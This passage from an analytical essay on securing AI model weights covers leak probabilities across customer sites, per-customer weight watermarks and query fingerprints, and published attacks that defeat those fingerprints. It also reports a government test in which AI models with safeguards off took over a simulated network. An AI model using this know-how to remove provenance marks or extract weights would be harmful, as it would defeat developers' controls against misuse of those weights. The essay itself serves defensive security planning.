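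Other estimates are longer. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, puts it at four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models, which include most of the leading downloadable ones, could fall up to nine months behind as their developers lose access to advanced chips. Three to nine months is a reasonable range.

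Suppose each of ten sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in any month. The chance of at least one leak is 3.0 percent over three months and 8.6 percent over nine. For a studio that needed to protect a film at those sites for 20 years, it would be 91 percent. Model weights need to stay secret for only a short time, which is the best reason to think that encrypting them can succeed where disc encryption failed. The shorter time would not protect a phone app with a million users, because the same monthly risk per user would mean about 30 leaks on the first day.

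Some of the value lasts longer. A model that a bank has trained on its confidential records may never have a free equivalent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A rival could use those techniques in its next model.

Lost revenue is only part of the harm. When weights leak, a developer can no longer stop its model from helping with hacking or weapons, and leaked films create no comparable danger. This harm should also shrink once similar models are free to download. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after its first demonstration, which steadily gives more people a reason to acquire it. Protecting the weights can still give defenders a few months to prepare, and a leak in the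 first week would take away most of that time.

### Marking each customer's copy

A studio can trace a pirated film by checking which versions of its scenes the copy contains, and a developer can trace leaked weights in the same way by sending each customer a slightly different set. Biddle and colleagues expected individual copies to be expensive, but it is not expensive to store a dozen versions of a model.

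Suppose the developer picks a million of the model's weights and moves each one up or down by the same tiny amount, following a different random pattern for each customer. When a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights to recover the changes. It then scores each customer by adding the sizes of the changes whose direction matches that customer's pattern and subtracting the sizes of the rest. If the tiny amount counts as 1, the customer who leaked the copy scores 1,000,000. An innocent customer's pattern matches only about half of the changes, so their score usually falls within 2,000 of zero.

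Customers who compare their copies can average them, which Biddle and colleagues considered very damaging to marks of this kind. In this example, if 12 customers averaged their copies, each would still score about 83,000, while an innocent customer would usually score within 600 of zero. A large model has room for so many small changes that simple averaging should not hide the culprits. A thief would do better to retrain the weights, for example, or to train a new model on the stolen model's answers. The new model would not contain the pattern.

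The developer also needs the leaked file for this test. If the thief offers the model only through a website, the developer can look for marks in its answers. Usually the developer trains the model to give odd answers to certain secret questions, then puts those questions to the suspect service. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, added 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it worse at ordinary tasks. The pairs remained after further training on standard data. With many pairs, a developer can give each customer a different combination, which makes it harder for customers to hide by pooling their copies.

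Such marks are much weaker against someone who is trying to defeat them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues defeated all ten of the recent model-identification schemes they attacked, while keeping the models useful.

Even a reliable mark identifies the source only after the leak. The developer can then sue the customer or refuse to supply its next model. That threat should deter a customer such as a bank, which has a reputation and assets to lose, and it may make the bank watch its staff more closely. It will not deter a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the bank, since the mark would point to the bank.

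### Whether AI makes a leak more likely

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) supports part of this. Two OpenAI models took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, less than a fifth of the budget RAND gives its weakest attacker.

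The models had some advantages. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Their task was to gain administrative control of ordinary Windows systems, so the result is not evidence that AI can extract a secret from a TEE.

An outside thief has to gain control of a site's servers and then get the weights out of the trusted execution environment. Let a be the chance of the first step and b the chance of the second once the first has succeeded, so the chance of theft at one site is p = a × b. If b is 2 percent and AI raises a from 5 to 50 percent, p rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of theft from at least one of ten sites then rises from 1.0 to 9.6 percent.

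A customer who wants to steal the model already controls the servers, so a is 1 and AI-assisted break-ins make no difference. With the same b, ten dishonest customers would give an 18 percent chance of a leak. Keeping b the same favors the developer, because customers can also attack the hardware physically.

AI could also raise b by helping people find flaws in chips and their firmware. The Astra models showed relevant skills during the test, devising new techniques and drawing on cryptography and operating system internals. Chip makers can use the same models to look for flaws first. But if a flaw is in the silicon, finding it early mainly helps the next generation of chips, and customers keep the old ones for years.

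A developer can try to stop its own model from helping attackers, but this works only while models without safeguards are less capable. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

### Phones, server halls and the developer's own sites

| | Consumer devices | Customers' server halls | Developer's own sites |
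|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Thousands to millions | Perhaps ten to a few hundred | A few |
| Who controls the hardware | Anyone who buys it | A known company under contract | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Likely thieves | Any owner | Outsiders, the customer's staff, or the customer itself | Outsiders and the developer's or provider's staff |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | Only if the customer cooperates | The developer can set and monitor them |
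| Response to a leak | An update to the app | No more keys for that site; legal action | An internal investigation; new controls |

"Break once, run everywhere" applies in full to consumer devices. So many people own these devices that a model worth copying is practically certain to leak, and the surveys of phone apps found that many developers did not encrypt their models. Encryption may still delay a competitor, but a developer should put a model on phones only if it would accept the model being published.

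The answer is much less clear for weights kept in customers' server halls. The chance of a leak could be low enough for many developers to accept if there are ten honest customers, the machines are approved, and the model will have free rivals within months. The same design would probably fail with 1,000 customers. It would also be a poor choice for a model whose theft could cause a disaster, because one undiscovered flaw in a chip could expose the model at every site. A developer that suspects a customer would also need guards who don't work for that customer.

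A developer that keeps its weights at its own sites gives customers nothing to decrypt, but the weights can still be stolen. They are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Developers also rent computers from several cloud companies, and American policy encourages them to run models in data centres abroad, where local staff or governments may be a threat. Of the AI chips used by leading American developers, only NVIDIA's GPUs had confidential computing built in, as far as elsiejang1 could tell from public documents. If a developer also uses Google's or Amazon's chips, its weights may therefore be less protected in some of its own data centres than they would be at a well-equipped bank.

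The developer should therefore ask how much customers add to its existing risk. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone steals the weights from its own sites, ten customers with a p of 0.1 percent raise the total to 5.9 percent, while ten with a p of 2 percent raise it to 22 percent. In the first case, the developer would reduce its risk more by removing the weights from its researchers' laptops than by turning the customers away.
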